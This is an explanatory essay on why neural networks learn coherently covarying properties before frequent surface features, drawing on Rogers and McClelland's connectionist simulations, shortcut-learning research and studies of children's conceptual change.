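# How neural networks learn rare but coherent properties and frequent surface features

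## What is the difference between a frequent surface feature and a rare but coherent property?

A surface feature is one that a learner meets often, or can extract easily from what it sees, whether or not other properties go with it. A coherent property belongs to a set of properties that tend to be present or absent together across many items and situations. For example, a dog's colour is a surface feature, which a child sees every time they meet the dog. Having a heart is a coherent property. The dog's heart and lungs come up far less often than its colour, but they are a better guide to what else is true of the animal. Things with a heart and lungs also breathe, grow and die, whereas a brown thing may be a dog, a table or a loaf of bread.

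Artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical connections, are trained on examples containing the same mixture. Depending on its training, a network may treat things as similar because they share a colour or because they live in the same way. Two groups of researchers have studied what determines the outcome. Connectionist psychologists, who model human thought with small neural networks, wanted to know how children's concepts form and change. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) observe that an object's shape, colour and texture are apparent at every encounter, while information about its insides or metabolism appears only sporadically. Machine-learning researchers took up the question after failures, such as image classifiers that judged an object by its texture or background. The two groups rarely cite each other and sometimes use the same word for different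 things, so most of what follows is definitions.

### How a network learns

A network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit holds a number called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Input units hold a description of the current case, and output units hold the network's prediction. Hidden units sit between them and have no assigned meaning. The weights start out small and random, so the first predictions are uninformative.

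Each training example pairs an input with the correct output, the target. The prediction error E measures the gap between the two, for instance as the sum of the squared differences over all the output units. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight w, how E would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers E:

Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. Rogers and McClelland used 0.005 in most of their simulations, so each example barely alters the network, and learning takes hundreds of passes through the training set.

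A weight that leads into one output unit changes only in response to that unit's error. A weight nearer the input affects many outputs, so its change is the sum of the changes due to each output's error. These changes add up when they are in the same direction and cancel when they are in opposite directions. Much of the later argument about coherent properties depends on this sum.

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in the hidden units. The network computes its predictions from this pattern, so inputs with similar patterns lead to similar predictions. If the patterns for dog and canary are close and the network learns something new about dogs, it will tend to predict the same of canaries. We can therefore see what a network has organised its knowledge around by checking which items have similar patterns.

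### Frequency, covariation, predictivity and availability

A property's frequency is how often it appears in training. Coherent covariation is the tendency of a set of properties to be present or absent together. A property that varies independently of the others is idiosyncratic. Coherent covariation builds on ordinary correlation between pairs of properties. In *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*, McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa (1997) computed these correlations from lists of features that people gave for everyday concepts. Fur and whiskers correlate in their data because the same animals (tigers, dogs, lions) tend to have both.

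The terms "predictivity" and "availability" come from work on classification, where a network must assign each input a label. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in training. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input, regardless of how predictive the feature is. Rogers and McClelland use "availability" to mean how often information appears, which is called frequency here.

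The following toy world has four items, and its numbers are invented. "Predictivity" is the share of items we would correctly label as "animal" or "not animal" using only that property, so 50% is chance.

| Property | Dog | Canary | Taxi | Kettle | Comes up, per 100 meetings | Predictivity for "animal" | Availability in a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is yellow | no | yes | yes | no | 100 | 50% | high |
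| Has eyes | yes | yes | no | no | 100 | 100% | lower (a few pixels) |
| Has a heart | yes | yes | no | no | 2 | 100% | none |
| Breathes | yes | yes | no | no | 2 | 100% | very low |
| Weighs over 2 kg | yes | no | yes | no | 2 | 50% | low |

Having eyes, having a heart and breathing form a coherent set because they vary together, while being yellow and weighing over two kilograms each vary independently. This difference is separate from frequency, since being yellow is as common as having eyes, and weighing over two kilograms is as rare as having a heart. Frequency also differs from availability. Eyes are present at every meeting but fill very little of the picture.

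A feature's predictivity depends on the label, but its covariation with other features does not. If the task were to pick out yellow things, yellowness would score 100% and having a heart would drop to chance, even though the four items were the same. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built a set of images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. For one series of experiments, they made the three features uncorrelated and trained some networks to name the shape, some the texture and some the colour. The feature that defined the label predicted it perfectly but did not covary with the other two.

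McRae and colleagues describe an odder case, in which every member of one category has both wings and a beak or has neither, while every member of another category has exactly one of the two. Wings and beak together identify the category without error. But if the four combinations are equally common, the two features are uncorrelated across all the items, and neither helps identify the category on its own. McRae and colleagues doubt that natural categories ever look like this. This pattern is called the "exclusive or" function in computing. Hermann and Lampinen use it in other experiments as their example of a feature that is hard to extract, because a network without hidden units cannot compute it.

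Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, put numbers on both predictivity and availability. Their artificial data start from two quantities, z_s and z_c, and a label y that is either +1 or −1. Each quantity follows a bell curve with a spread of 1, centred on +μ when the label is +1 and on −μ when it is −1. The predictivity ρ of a quantity is the chance that its sign matches the label:

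ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

With μ at about 1.28, ρ is 0.9, and a guess from the sign alone is right nine times in ten. Hermann and colleagues blend the two quantities into an input of 100 numbers, giving each quantity its own random direction and its own multiplier, the amplification α. A feature with a large α takes up more of the input, as a large object takes up more of a photograph. They can also pass a feature through several layers of a fixed random network, which they call nesting, so that a learner has to undo those layers to recover it. Neither manipulation changes ρ, so they can make the less predictive feature the easier one to extract.

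### Three meanings of "rare"

A property can be true of many items and still be rare in the learner's experience. Every dog and canary has a heart, but a child hears about hearts only now and then. Rogers and McClelland imitate this in one simulation by initially presenting appearance properties, such as colour, 100 times as often as other properties.

A property can also be rare because few items have it. Only a few kinds of animal carry their young in a pouch, even though someone who watches kangaroos will see pouches constantly. Such a property can still be coherent if it occurs with other properties, as pouches do with giving birth to tiny, undeveloped young. One dog's torn ear is just as uncommon, but it isn't associated with any other property.

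The remaining meaning applies to classification, where the property itself can be common but the evidence that separates it from a surface feature is rare. Hermann and colleagues mention the hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's than like other cats' fur. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cats, ten of them hairless. Every photograph shows a cat's shape, which is the core feature because it defines the label and still predicts it when conditions change. Furry texture is a shortcut feature, which is easy to extract and predicts the label in the training data, but not reliably elsewhere. Researchers call its link with the label a spurious correlation. In the 990 furry photographs (the majority group), shape and texture lead to the same answer. A network that relies on fur makes errors only on the ten hairless cats (the minority group).

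Results from one of these situations do not carry over to another. With enough training, a network might well learn about hearts from scattered mentions, but that would not be a reason to expect another network to stop relying on fur because of ten photographs.

### Predicting many properties and predicting one label

The connectionist work and the shortcut work also train their networks on different tasks. Rogers and McClelland use a network that David Rumelhart designed around 1990. Its input specifies an item, such as "robin", and a kind of question, such as "can" or "has", and its output has a unit for every property in the training set. In the basic version, each item has its own input unit, so the inputs for a canary and a sunflower are no more alike than those for a canary and an oak. The yellowness that canaries and sunflowers share is a property the network has to predict, like wings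 and growth, and is not part of the input.

In this set-up, coherence is a relation among the properties the network learns to predict. Growing, moving and having skin are separate targets, but their errors all reach the same early weights and, for a given animal, tend to change them in the same way. These shared changes make two animals' representations similar.

An image classifier receives an object's colour, texture, shape and background together and has only one label to predict, so there is no set of targets whose errors could reinforce one another. Instead, the input features compete, and the network can learn shortcuts because any feature that correlates with the label can lower its error. Availability distinguishes these features, but frequency, meaning how often a property comes up in training, hardly does, since every photograph of a cat has both a texture and a shape.

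"Surface feature" therefore means something slightly different in each tradition. In one it is a target that comes up often, and in the other it is a part of the input that is easy to extract. The dog's colour is both, because a child sees it every time and without effort. Hermann and Lampinen cite both lines of work. They start from Andrew Saxe and colleagues' finding that simplified, purely linear networks first learn the features that account for most of the variance in their data, and ask how the difficulty of extracting a feature interacts with its strength. The distinction is even less clear in language models, because each word in a text is first a target to predict and then part of the input for predicting the next word.

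### Reliance and decodability

Whatever task a network learns, its representation can contain a feature that doesn't affect its output. Reliance is how much a feature changes the output, and decodability is how well the feature can be read from the representation, whether or not it affects the output.

Hermann and Lampinen measure how decodable a feature is by freezing a network, recording its activity for many images, and training a separate single-layer classifier, called a probe, to identify the feature from that activity. They also tested untrained networks. In one layer of an untrained AlexNet, a standard image-recognition design, the probe identified colour perfectly. On another set of images, large letters made up of small copies of a different letter, it could identify either letter with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. These networks had learned no task for which they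 could have relied on colour or letters, so some of what a probe finds is left over from the input.

Probes have other weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. A probe on a language model can also score well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, which gives a probe random labels for the same words to measure how well it can score by memorising alone.

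To measure how much a network relies on a feature, researchers have to change its inputs or internal representations and observe the effect on its output. Hermann and colleagues give a trained classifier 900 test inputs that evenly cover every combination of two features, a shortcut and a core feature, and compare how closely its decisions follow each one. The score runs from −1 (core only) to +1 (shortcut only). Because some use of the shortcut can be statistically optimal, they subtract the score of the best possible classifier and call the remainder shortcut bias. With language models, researchers more often intervene inside the network. Elazar and colleagues find the direction a probe uses to predict a feature, remove it from the representation, and measure how much the model's performance changes.

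Either measure can be high when the other is low. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks process an image as a set of patches. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the patches that contained objects, but replacing the activity of those patches with activity from another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a language model's true-or-false judgements and found that many of the features a probe used had little effect on the model's answers, while a smaller group influenced both the probe and the answers.

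Comparisons of networks' representations can be biased towards some features over others. In networks trained to compute several features at once, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that some features dominated the activity because, for example, they were simpler, more prevalent or learned earlier. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that a network trained on an easy and a hard task together can have representations very similar to those of a network trained on the easy task alone, so comparing them barely reveals an important part of its computation. Rogers and McClelland's tree diagrams of their networks' concepts group items by the distance between their patterns. If items cluster by colour in such a diagram, that is good evidence about similarity, but weaker evidence that the network has learned nothing about their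 hearts.

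## Why do networks learn properties that occur together before properties that vary alone?

In Rumelhart's network, learning one property helps the network learn the others that occur with it, because their errors change the shared early weights in the same direction. A property that varies alone doesn't get this help, and training on the next item often reverses what the network has just learned about it. Rogers and McClelland traced this process in a version of the network with four plants and four animals.

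### A network with eight items

The items are pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. The input has one unit for each item and four units for relations: "isa" for an item's names, "is" for its appearance, "can" for its behaviour and "has" for its parts. The item units feed a representation layer of eight units. This layer and the relation units feed a hidden layer, which feeds an output layer with one unit for each of 36 properties. To ask what a canary can do, the experimenter switches on "canary" and "can". A fully trained network activates "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing", and leaves the other outputs off.

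The relation units do not connect to the representation layer, so the canary input produces the same pattern there whichever relation it is paired with. Rogers and McClelland tracked how these patterns changed during training. In each epoch (one pass through the training set), the network was trained once on every pairing of item and relation, in random order. After about 3,500 epochs, every output was within 0.1 of its target.

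The random initial weights gave all eight items nearly the same pattern, and no clear grouping had appeared after 50 epochs. By epoch 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but the finer groups had not formed, and the oak's pattern was closer to the rose's than to the pine's. By epoch 150, the trees had separated from the flowers and the birds from the fish. Individual items separated last. Psychologists call this order, from broad distinctions to fine ones, progressive differentiation.

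The training set contains the differences between a canary and a salmon from the first epoch, so the network's patterns for them could have started moving apart then. It isn't obvious why this happens in stages instead.

### Where errors add up and where they cancel

Rogers and McClelland trained the network by backpropagation, which works out the weight changes for gradient descent layer by layer, starting from the output. It gives each unit an error signal, δ. For an output unit, δ is the target minus the activation, multiplied by the slope of the unit's activation function. For a unit j further back, it is:

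δ_j = f′(net_j) · Σ_k w_jk δ_k

Here w_jk is the weight from unit j to a unit k in the next layer, and f′(net_j) is the slope of unit j's activation function at its current input. The weight from a unit i to unit j then changes by

Δw_ij = ε · a_i · δ_j

where a_i is the activation of unit i and ε is again the learning rate.

Suppose that the robin, canary, salmon and sunfish all have the same pattern in the representation, and that every output is 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The weights from the representation to each output then change according to that output's total error across the four animals. "Can move" is true of all four, so its error is +0.5 each time, for a total of +2. "Can fly" gives +0.5 for the robin and the canary but −0.5 for the salmon and the sunfish, so the changes cancel. "Can sing" gives +0.5 for the canary and −0.5 for each of the other three, for a total of −1,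 so the network temporarily learns that animals don't sing.

At first, though, the plants have the same pattern as the animals, so even "can move" cancels. Only properties that are true of everything, such as "can grow", do not cancel. The other set of weights, from the item units to the representation layer, separates the plants from the animals. The canary's input unit is active only when the canary is present, so the weights leaving it change only in response to the canary's errors. These errors are much like the robin's and, to a lesser extent, the salmon's, since all three move and have skin. The weights leaving the animal units therefore change in a similar direction, and those leaving the plant units change in another.

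This drift is slow at first, because the formula for δ_j multiplies each error by the weight it travels back through, and those weights are still small and random. Once the animals' patterns differ slightly from the plants', the network can use that difference to predict "can move", so the weights leading to "can move" grow. The error on "can move" then travels back through larger weights and pushes the two groups' patterns further apart, which makes those weights more useful. The error on "can fly" isn't amplified this way while the birds and fish share a pattern, because the changes to the weights leading to "can fly" keep cancelling.

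Rogers and McClelland checked this by measuring the error signals that reached the representation layer when the input was the canary. As the plants and animals began to separate, properties like "can move" sent back a much stronger signal than properties like "can fly" or "can sing". That signal faded once the network had learned to activate "can move" correctly. By then, weak signals from wings, gills, flying and swimming had begun to separate the birds from the fish, and the same feedback started again for those two groups.

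A network can learn a property quickly without that property organising its representation. The network learned "can grow" sooner than almost any other property, but the error on it pushes all eight items in the same direction, so it doesn't make some items more alike than others. A property can shape the representation only if it varies between items and other properties vary with it.

Rogers and McClelland also compared "is yellow", which is true of the canary, the daisy and the sunfish, with "has wings", which is true of only the robin and the canary. The network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow, even though yellow was more frequent. It learned the colour at about the same time as "can sing", once the canary's pattern had separated from the robin's.

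The network learns stronger patterns of covariation first (a later section gives the mathematics). In this training set, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, so the network learns that distinction first, but it has no general preference for broad categories. Rogers and McClelland expect a broad distinction with little coherent structure behind it, such as toys versus tools, to emerge later.

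Rogers and McClelland think something similar may happen in infancy. Their *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2007) cites experiments in which infants of seven to nine months distinguished animals from furniture, but not yet birds from fish or chairs from tables. Psychologists disagree about what such results mean. Rogers and McClelland's *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition* describes work by David Rakison in which 12-month-olds seemed to group objects by whether they had legs or wheels, treating a truck body on animal legs much like an animal. Rakison concluded that large moving parts stand out to infants from the start. But Sabina Pauen gave 11-month-olds toy animals and toy furniture that had similar legs and textures, with knobs on the furniture identical to the animals' eyes, and the infants still told the two kinds apart. Rogers and McClelland suggest that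 legs might come to stand out because they vary together with many other properties. The simulation makes this plausible, but it can't rule out that infants also start with some preferences.

### Coherent and independent properties at equal frequency

The comparison between wings and yellow isn't a clean test, because the plants and animals are already arranged in a hierarchy and their properties differ in frequency. So Rogers and McClelland built an artificial training set in which frequency could make no difference. It had 16 numbered items and 24 properties named with arbitrary letters. Each item had six properties, and each property was true of exactly four items.

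Half of the properties were coherent. Items 1 to 4 all had properties A, B and C, and no other item had any of the three. Items 5 to 8 shared another set of three, and so on. The remaining 12 properties, which had lower-case letters, were scattered across the groups. Property d, for instance, was true of items 3, 6, 10 and 13, which had no other property in common. Each item had three coherent properties and three scattered ones. The training set had no category names, so no label marked items 1 to 4 as a group.

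Rogers and McClelland trained the network for 18,000 epochs, by which time it activated every correct property above 0.7. They ran the training five times, each from different random weights, and averaged the results. The network learned the coherent properties of all 16 items quickly and took much longer to learn the scattered ones. It also grouped the items by their coherent properties, so items 1 to 4 had similar representations, while the representations of the four items with property d were quite different from one another.

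The network could have grouped items by either A or d, since each had four items. Giving items 1 to 4 similar patterns reduces the error on three properties at once, whereas giving items 3, 6, 10 and 13 similar patterns would reduce the error on d but make their other properties harder to predict.

In a further version, each item had six coherent properties, six scattered ones and three pairs. The two properties in a pair always occurred together but were unrelated to any others. The network learned the paired properties faster than the scattered ones but far more slowly than the coherent ones, so one perfectly correlated partner brought only part of the benefit of a whole covarying set.

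People seem to be sensitive to the same difference. Rogers and McClelland describe an experiment by Dorrit Billman and James Knutson in which participants studied drawings of unfamiliar creatures in various settings. Two of the seven attributes were strongly correlated for every participant, and for some participants these two also correlated with another two. Everyone later saw pairs of new drawings and chose the one more like what they had studied. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the drawing with the correlated attributes if those attributes had also correlated with the other two.

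A property can also be coherent within one category and idiosyncratic within another. Rogers and McClelland added size and brightness to a larger set of plants and animals. All the trees were large and all the flowers small, but both could be bright or dull. All the birds were bright and all the fish dull, but both could be large or small. They then gave the trained network new objects that varied in size and brightness. Its representations grouped the objects by size when they had roots and by brightness when they had skin. Similarly, children in an experiment by Jason Macario generalised a new fact by colour if they thought the objects were food, and by shape if they thought they were toys.

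The artificial training set is an extreme case, because its coherent properties never occur apart. Real categories have exceptions, and the same mechanism leads to mistakes on them.

### The pine's leaves and the canary's song

Rogers and McClelland looked at how a network learned two exceptions in a set of 21 plants and animals. The pine was the only one of the eight plants without leaves, and the canary was the only one of the 13 animals that could sing. By epoch 1,500, training had presented the correct answer to each question 150 times, but the network still strongly activated "has leaves" for the pine and did not activate "can sing" for the canary. It was correct on properties that each shared with similar items, activating "can fly" for the canary and not activating "has legs" for the pine.

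The earlier arithmetic explains both errors. While the plants have similar patterns, training on seven of them raises the "has leaves" output and only training on the pine lowers it. The canary is just as outnumbered by animals that can't sing. With further training, the patterns for the pine and the canary move away from their neighbours', and the errors shrink until the network gets both answers right.

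An illusory correlation is what psychologists call a link that someone reports between an object and a property even though their own experience contradicts it. In a study cited by Rogers and McClelland, Christine Massey and Rochel Gelman showed children a photograph of an echidna, a furry-looking animal, in which its feet were not visible. Some children said that it could move "because it has feet", though they agreed that the picture showed no feet. Others denied that a statue had feet, although they could see them. Many psychologists took such answers as a sign that children reason from a theory of what makes things move.

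Rogers and McClelland simulated the echidna example by giving a partly trained network a new object and the single fact that it had fur. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activity of the representation units until the network came as close as it could to activating "has fur". The resulting pattern resembled those of the familiar mammals, so the network also activated "has legs" and "can move". Covariation is therefore enough to produce the false belief. It is less clear whether covariation explains why the children gave feet, of all the echidna's likely properties, as the reason it could move. That question is part of the dispute over causal theories, discussed later.

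### Why distinctive properties still matter to people

The network learns a property that belongs to only one or two things late, and often gets it wrong. But such properties can help people identify things. A hump is a better clue that an animal is a camel than a tail is, because many animals have tails. Psychologists measure a feature's distinctiveness as 1/C, where C is the number of concepts that have it, so "rare" here means that few concepts have the feature.

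Mirman and Magnuson tested whether two things seem more alike when they share a rare feature than when they share a common one. In their first experiment, 45 students rated the similarity of pairs of concepts from 0 to 5. Pairs that shared at least one feature found in no other concept averaged 2.02, while pairs that shared the same number of common features averaged 1.62. Most of these pairs had only one feature in common, so the students may have just noticed an odd resemblance. Mirman and Magnuson therefore ran a second experiment with 75 students and pairs that had more in common. Pairs whose shared features were relatively rare scored 3.30, against 3.00 for pairs whose shared features were common.

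These results seem to contradict the simulations, but they come from students who had known the concepts for years. Rogers and McClelland's results are mostly about the order in which a network learns properties, and by the end of training the network has learned the idiosyncratic ones as well. Mirman and Magnuson also didn't separate rare features that covary with others from rare features that stand alone, so a shared rare feature could have been either coherent or idiosyncratic.

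Trained networks differ in which features become active first. Mirman and Magnuson compare two earlier models that received an arbitrary code for a written word and had to activate the features of its meaning. In a model by Billi Randall and colleagues, activity flowed only from input to output, and distinctive features became active more slowly and less accurately than shared ones. A model by George Cree and colleagues also had connections among the feature units, so one feature could help activate another. In this model, distinctive features became active faster and more accurately than shared ones. The network had developed strong weights from the word to its distinctive features and from those features to the rest, so a camel's hump, for example, became active first and helped activate its legs and tail.

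Mirman and Magnuson retrained Cree's model on 541 concepts and tested it on the students' word pairs. The model reproduced the effect of rare features for the second experiment, but the difference for the first was too small to be reliable. They also report that the model's average error was lower for rare features. However, a network can achieve low error on a feature of one concept by almost always leaving it off, since it should be off for the other 540. The rare features also came on reliably for the concepts that had them, which is stronger evidence.

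Connections among the features don't always favour distinctive ones. *Integrated deep visual and semantic attractor neural networks predict fMRI pattern-information* describes a similar attractor network (one whose activity settles into a stable pattern over repeated steps) that took its input from a model of vision. It activated shared features sooner than distinctive ones, although both became highly active in the end. The input probably explains the difference. Animals with tails and legs tend to look alike, so a picture provides direct evidence of these shared features, while the spelling of "camel" doesn't.

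The evidence from naming experiments is also unsettled. *The roles of shared vs. distinctive conceptual features in lexical access* proposes that thinking of a beard helps people name a goat because it activates that one concept, whereas thinking of a tail activates dozens of competing animals. In a commentary on that paper, *Can the humped animal's knee conceal its name?*, Montefinese and Vinson (2015) warn that studies of the role of such features have produced conflicting results.

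Rogers and McClelland's mechanism allows distinctive properties a special role, but their basic network can't fully reproduce it. Activity in the network never flows from the properties back to the representation, so activating "has a hump" can't help it settle on the camel. Rogers and McClelland treat this as a simplification and assume that activity flows both ways in the brain. The method they used for the echidna substitutes for the missing backward connections. If they gave a fully trained network only the fact "can sing", the same method should lead it to the canary's pattern, because no other item has that property.

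People can depend on distinctive properties and still easily lose their knowledge of them after brain damage. Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the weights leading into the trained network's representation layer. With moderate noise, the canary input still activated "can move" at 0.90 and "has wings" at 0.82, but "can sing" had fallen to 0.61. After a small shift, the canary's pattern is still close to those of other animals, for which "can move" is also correct, but "can sing" is correct only for the canary. They compare this with J. L., a patient who was gradually losing his knowledge of meanings. In September 1991, he could still name a drawing of a swan. Six months later he called it a bird, and by March 1993 he called it an animal.

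## Can a network reorganise its concepts around properties it seldom sees?

At least one small network has done this. Rogers and McClelland trained a network that at first grouped living things mostly by colour and later separated plants from animals, although its training stayed the same throughout. The networks in the previous section only split broad groups into narrower ones. Children's concepts also seem to change in ways that splitting can't produce, and Rogers and McClelland asked whether the same learning mechanism could explain those changes.

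### What Carey found in children

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argued in her 1985 book *Conceptual Change in Childhood* that children rebuild their understanding of living things between about four and ten years old. Much of her evidence comes from inductive projection, in which an experimenter teaches someone a new fact about one thing and asks what else it is true of. In one study, the experimenter said that people have an organ called a spleen (or, for older children and adults, an omentum) and asked which other things have one.

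The older the participants were, the fewer kinds of things they thought had a spleen. Rogers and McClelland report that four-year-olds extended "has a spleen" in the same pattern as eight of ten other properties of people. Older children and adults used different patterns for different properties. For example, they attributed eating and breathing to animals fairly evenly, but thinking to far fewer animals.

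These changes all make concepts more specific, but Carey also found one that joined concepts together. Adults attributed properties like eating and breathing to plants as well as animals, which four-year-olds rarely did. Carey concluded that the separate concepts of animal and plant had merged into the concept of a living thing, a kind of change she called coalescence. A four-year-old may know that animals and plants both grow, but in Carey's view they don't yet have the concept of a living thing, because they don't reason with it. They might explain growth like a person's behaviour, by saying that something "gets the idea" from other things that grow. Ten-year-olds understand growing, eating, reproducing and dying as results of the same bodily processes.

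Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, distinguishes reorganising concepts from correcting a mistaken belief. Some preschool children insist that cars are alive. Carey thinks it unlikely that these children share the adult concept of life and are merely wrong about cars. She argues that they have built a different framework for understanding animals, so telling them the truth about cars wouldn't give them the adult concept.

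Children who seem to lack a concept of living things may sometimes just be confused by the word "alive". *The effects of naming practices on children's understanding of living things*, by Anggoro, Waxman and Medin, reports that English-speaking children had clear difficulty with "alive" and how it relates to "animal", while Indonesian-speaking children had none. The researchers suggest that children's biological concepts depend partly on how their community names things. In other experiments, children connected plants with animals more readily when the question avoided the word "alive".

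Carey thought that for their concepts to change, children needed to learn a great deal about feeding, reproduction, death and the insides of bodies, and that a short course of lessons wouldn't be enough. But she said little about how accumulating facts could regroup a child's concepts. Rogers and McClelland proposed that Rumelhart's network could supply the mechanism.

### How a newly taught property spreads

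They first examined how children's answers become more specific. The training set had 21 items: four trees, four flowers, four birds, four fish and five mammals. The network also had an output unit for an invented property, "queem", which never came up in ordinary training. After 500 epochs, they paused the training and taught the network a single fact about the maple, either that it can queem, that it has a queem, or that it is queem. They adjusted only the weights from the hidden layer to the queem unit, and stopped when the unit's activation passed 0.9. Then they tested the network on all 21 items, using the same relation. They repeated the test after 2,500 epochs.

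| Fact taught about the maple | Spread after 500 epochs | Spread after 2,500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| It can queem | All the plants | All the plants |
| It has a queem | All the plants | Only the trees |
| It is queem | All the plants, and the animals to a small degree | Mostly the plants, but unevenly, and some other things that look like the maple |

The differences arise in the hidden layer, which combines an item's pattern with the relation and gradually comes to reflect which items are alike in each respect. The only thing a plant can do in this training set is grow, so all the plants have very similar hidden patterns when "can" is active, and a new ability generalises to all of them. When "has" is active, the trees' patterns differ from the flowers', because trees and flowers have different parts. When "is" is active, the canary is as close to the flowers as to the other birds, because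 the training set describes both canaries and flowers as pretty.

Children also generalise different kinds of facts in different ways. Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman showed children pictures of a brontosaurus and a rhinoceros, and told them that the "dinosaur" had cold blood and the rhinoceros had warm blood. The experimenter then showed them a triceratops, which looked more like the rhinoceros, but called it a dinosaur. The children tended to go by the name and infer that it had cold blood. Their inferences about weight were less consistent, but were influenced by how similar the animals looked.

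Rogers and McClelland imitated this experiment by giving a partly trained network two new animals, and then a third that looked like one of them and had the other's name. The network inferred that the third animal had the same blood as its namesake, activating "cold blood" at 0.82 and "warm blood" at 0.14. But it inferred weight from appearance, activating "one ton" at 0.61 and "ten tons" at 0.31. Things with the same name in its training set usually had the same parts, so the network had learned to use similar hidden patterns for questions about names and questions about parts, although it had learned nothing about blood and names in general.

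This tendency to reuse patterns across relations becomes important for coalescence, which neither of these simulations produced.

### From colour groups to plants and animals

To look for coalescence, Rogers and McClelland trained the network in three ways on 16 items. They left out the mammals to make the diagrams easier to read.

After 500 epochs of training on appearance alone, the network grouped the items mainly by colour, with the rose, robin, salmon and maple in a red group and the daisy, canary, sunflower and sunfish in a yellow one. After further training on all the relations, the colour groups broke up, and the network grouped the items as trees, flowers, birds and fish.

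The next network was trained on every relation from the start, but questions about names, parts and abilities at first appeared only once for every 100 presentations of appearance. That number rose by one every ten epochs, until the relations were equally common after 1,000 epochs. This network also grouped the items by colour at first, and these groups were visible at epoch 120. By epoch 650 it had regrouped the items, though the other relations were still only about two-thirds as common as appearance.

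Rogers and McClelland describe these two results as fairly obvious. A network that organises its representations around the structure of its training data should reorganise them when the data change. The results could explain how a child's concepts change after starting biology lessons, but they don't show that a network can reorganise without a change in its training data.

The remaining simulation tested this by keeping the training constant. For every question about an item, the network also had to activate that item's appearance properties. For example, it had to activate "is red" and "has wings" when asked what a robin has, and "is red" and "can fly" when asked what a robin can do. It had to activate parts, abilities and names only when asked about them. The training set used six relations because it treated general names like "animal", basic names like "bird" and specific names like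 "robin" as separate relations. If the six came up equally often, the network received feedback on the robin's colour six times as often as on its wings.

After 500 epochs, the network had formed several small clusters, largely based on appearance. One contained the rose, robin and salmon, which are all red, and the sunflower, which isn't. Rogers and McClelland think the sunflower joined them because it is pretty like the rose and big like the salmon. The sunfish, daisy and canary formed another cluster. By epoch 2,500, the network had grouped the canary with the other birds, the daisy with the other flowers and the sunfish with the other fish, and had separated the plants from the animals. It couldn't have reached this arrangement by subdividing the earlier clusters.

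### Why the rarer properties win in the end

In Rogers and McClelland's account, frequent properties influence the first representations most, and covariation between properties matters more later. The network gets colour feedback on every trial, so errors on "is yellow" pull the patterns for the canary, daisy and sunfish together early on. But yellow things have little else in common, while birds share wings, feathers, flight and the name "bird". Each of these properties comes up less often than colour, but they all pull the canary's pattern towards the robin's.

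Colour probably also loses its early dominance because the network learns the colours, so the error signal from "is yellow" fades, as the signal from "can move" did in the eight-item network. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that feedback about colour pulls the canary towards the daisy with a force of 6, while four bird properties each pull it towards the robin with a force of 1. At first, the pull towards the daisy is stronger, at 6 against 4. If the error on colour then falls to a tenth while the errors on the bird properties fall only by half, the forces become 0.6 and 2, and the canary moves towards the robin. The network can still activate "is yellow" for the canary, the daisy and the sunfish, because quite different patterns can produce the same output.

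The bird properties can combine in this way only if their errors reach the same weights, a requirement that Rogers and McClelland call the convergence principle. They concluded that networks whose design doesn't meet it would not be sensitive to coherent covariation. The shared hidden layer also helps, because the network tends to process the relations similarly until training differentiates them. So the reorganisation depends on the network's design as well as its training data.

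### Did the training data guarantee the result?

Rogers and McClelland chose which properties would be coherent and which would be frequent, and they made the two sets almost completely separate. They acknowledge that colour covaries with other properties to some degree in nature, and say they made it more arbitrary to show how the network works. They don't claim that children organise their concepts by colour. With more realistic colours and shapes, the early clusters would presumably look more like the later ones, so the network would have less to reorganise.

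The choice of rare properties is harder to defend. Rogers and McClelland include an object's parts and how it moves among the things a child can observe at every encounter with it. In the simulation, though, wings, scales and flying come up only when the question is about parts or abilities. These features represent hearts, metabolism and other properties that children seldom hear about. A simulation closer to a child's experience would make wings as frequent as colour, and then the frequent properties would themselves be coherent.

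The less frequent properties also include names, so the network was learning to call some items plants and others animals while it regrouped them. This makes the simulation a weaker test of whether a network can discover the division from parts and abilities alone. But children hear such names too, and the network in the previous section found groups without any names.

The simulation differs most from Carey's findings in which groups merged. Carey described children who already distinguished animals from plants and later joined them as living things. The network started with groups of similar-looking items and ended with plants and animals as its two main groups. This shows that a network can form a new group out of items from several old ones, but not that it can form the concept of a living thing, which was Carey's interest. The network could not easily have formed that concept, because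 every item in its training set was a living thing.

Rogers and McClelland say they were trying to reproduce the kinds of change Carey described, not the specific answers given by the children she studied. They also mention colleagues who doubt that adults fully merge their concepts of plants and animals, and who think people can recognise how much the two have in common and still feel that they are fundamentally different. Rogers and McClelland reply that their approach allows for both outcomes. Some people might reorganise all their knowledge of living things around biology, while others might use the shared biology only in certain situations, such as when they recall what they learned at school. These replies make sense, but predicting which outcome will occur would require further evidence about people's experience.

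The evidence for reorganisation under constant training comes from diagrams of which patterns were similar, while Carey's evidence was about the inferences children made. The tests of how "queem" spreads did look at inferences, but they used a network whose training did not include appearance in every answer. A closer comparison would be to teach "queem" to the reorganising network and check whether the property spread from the canary to the daisy at epoch 500, and to the robin at epoch 2,500.

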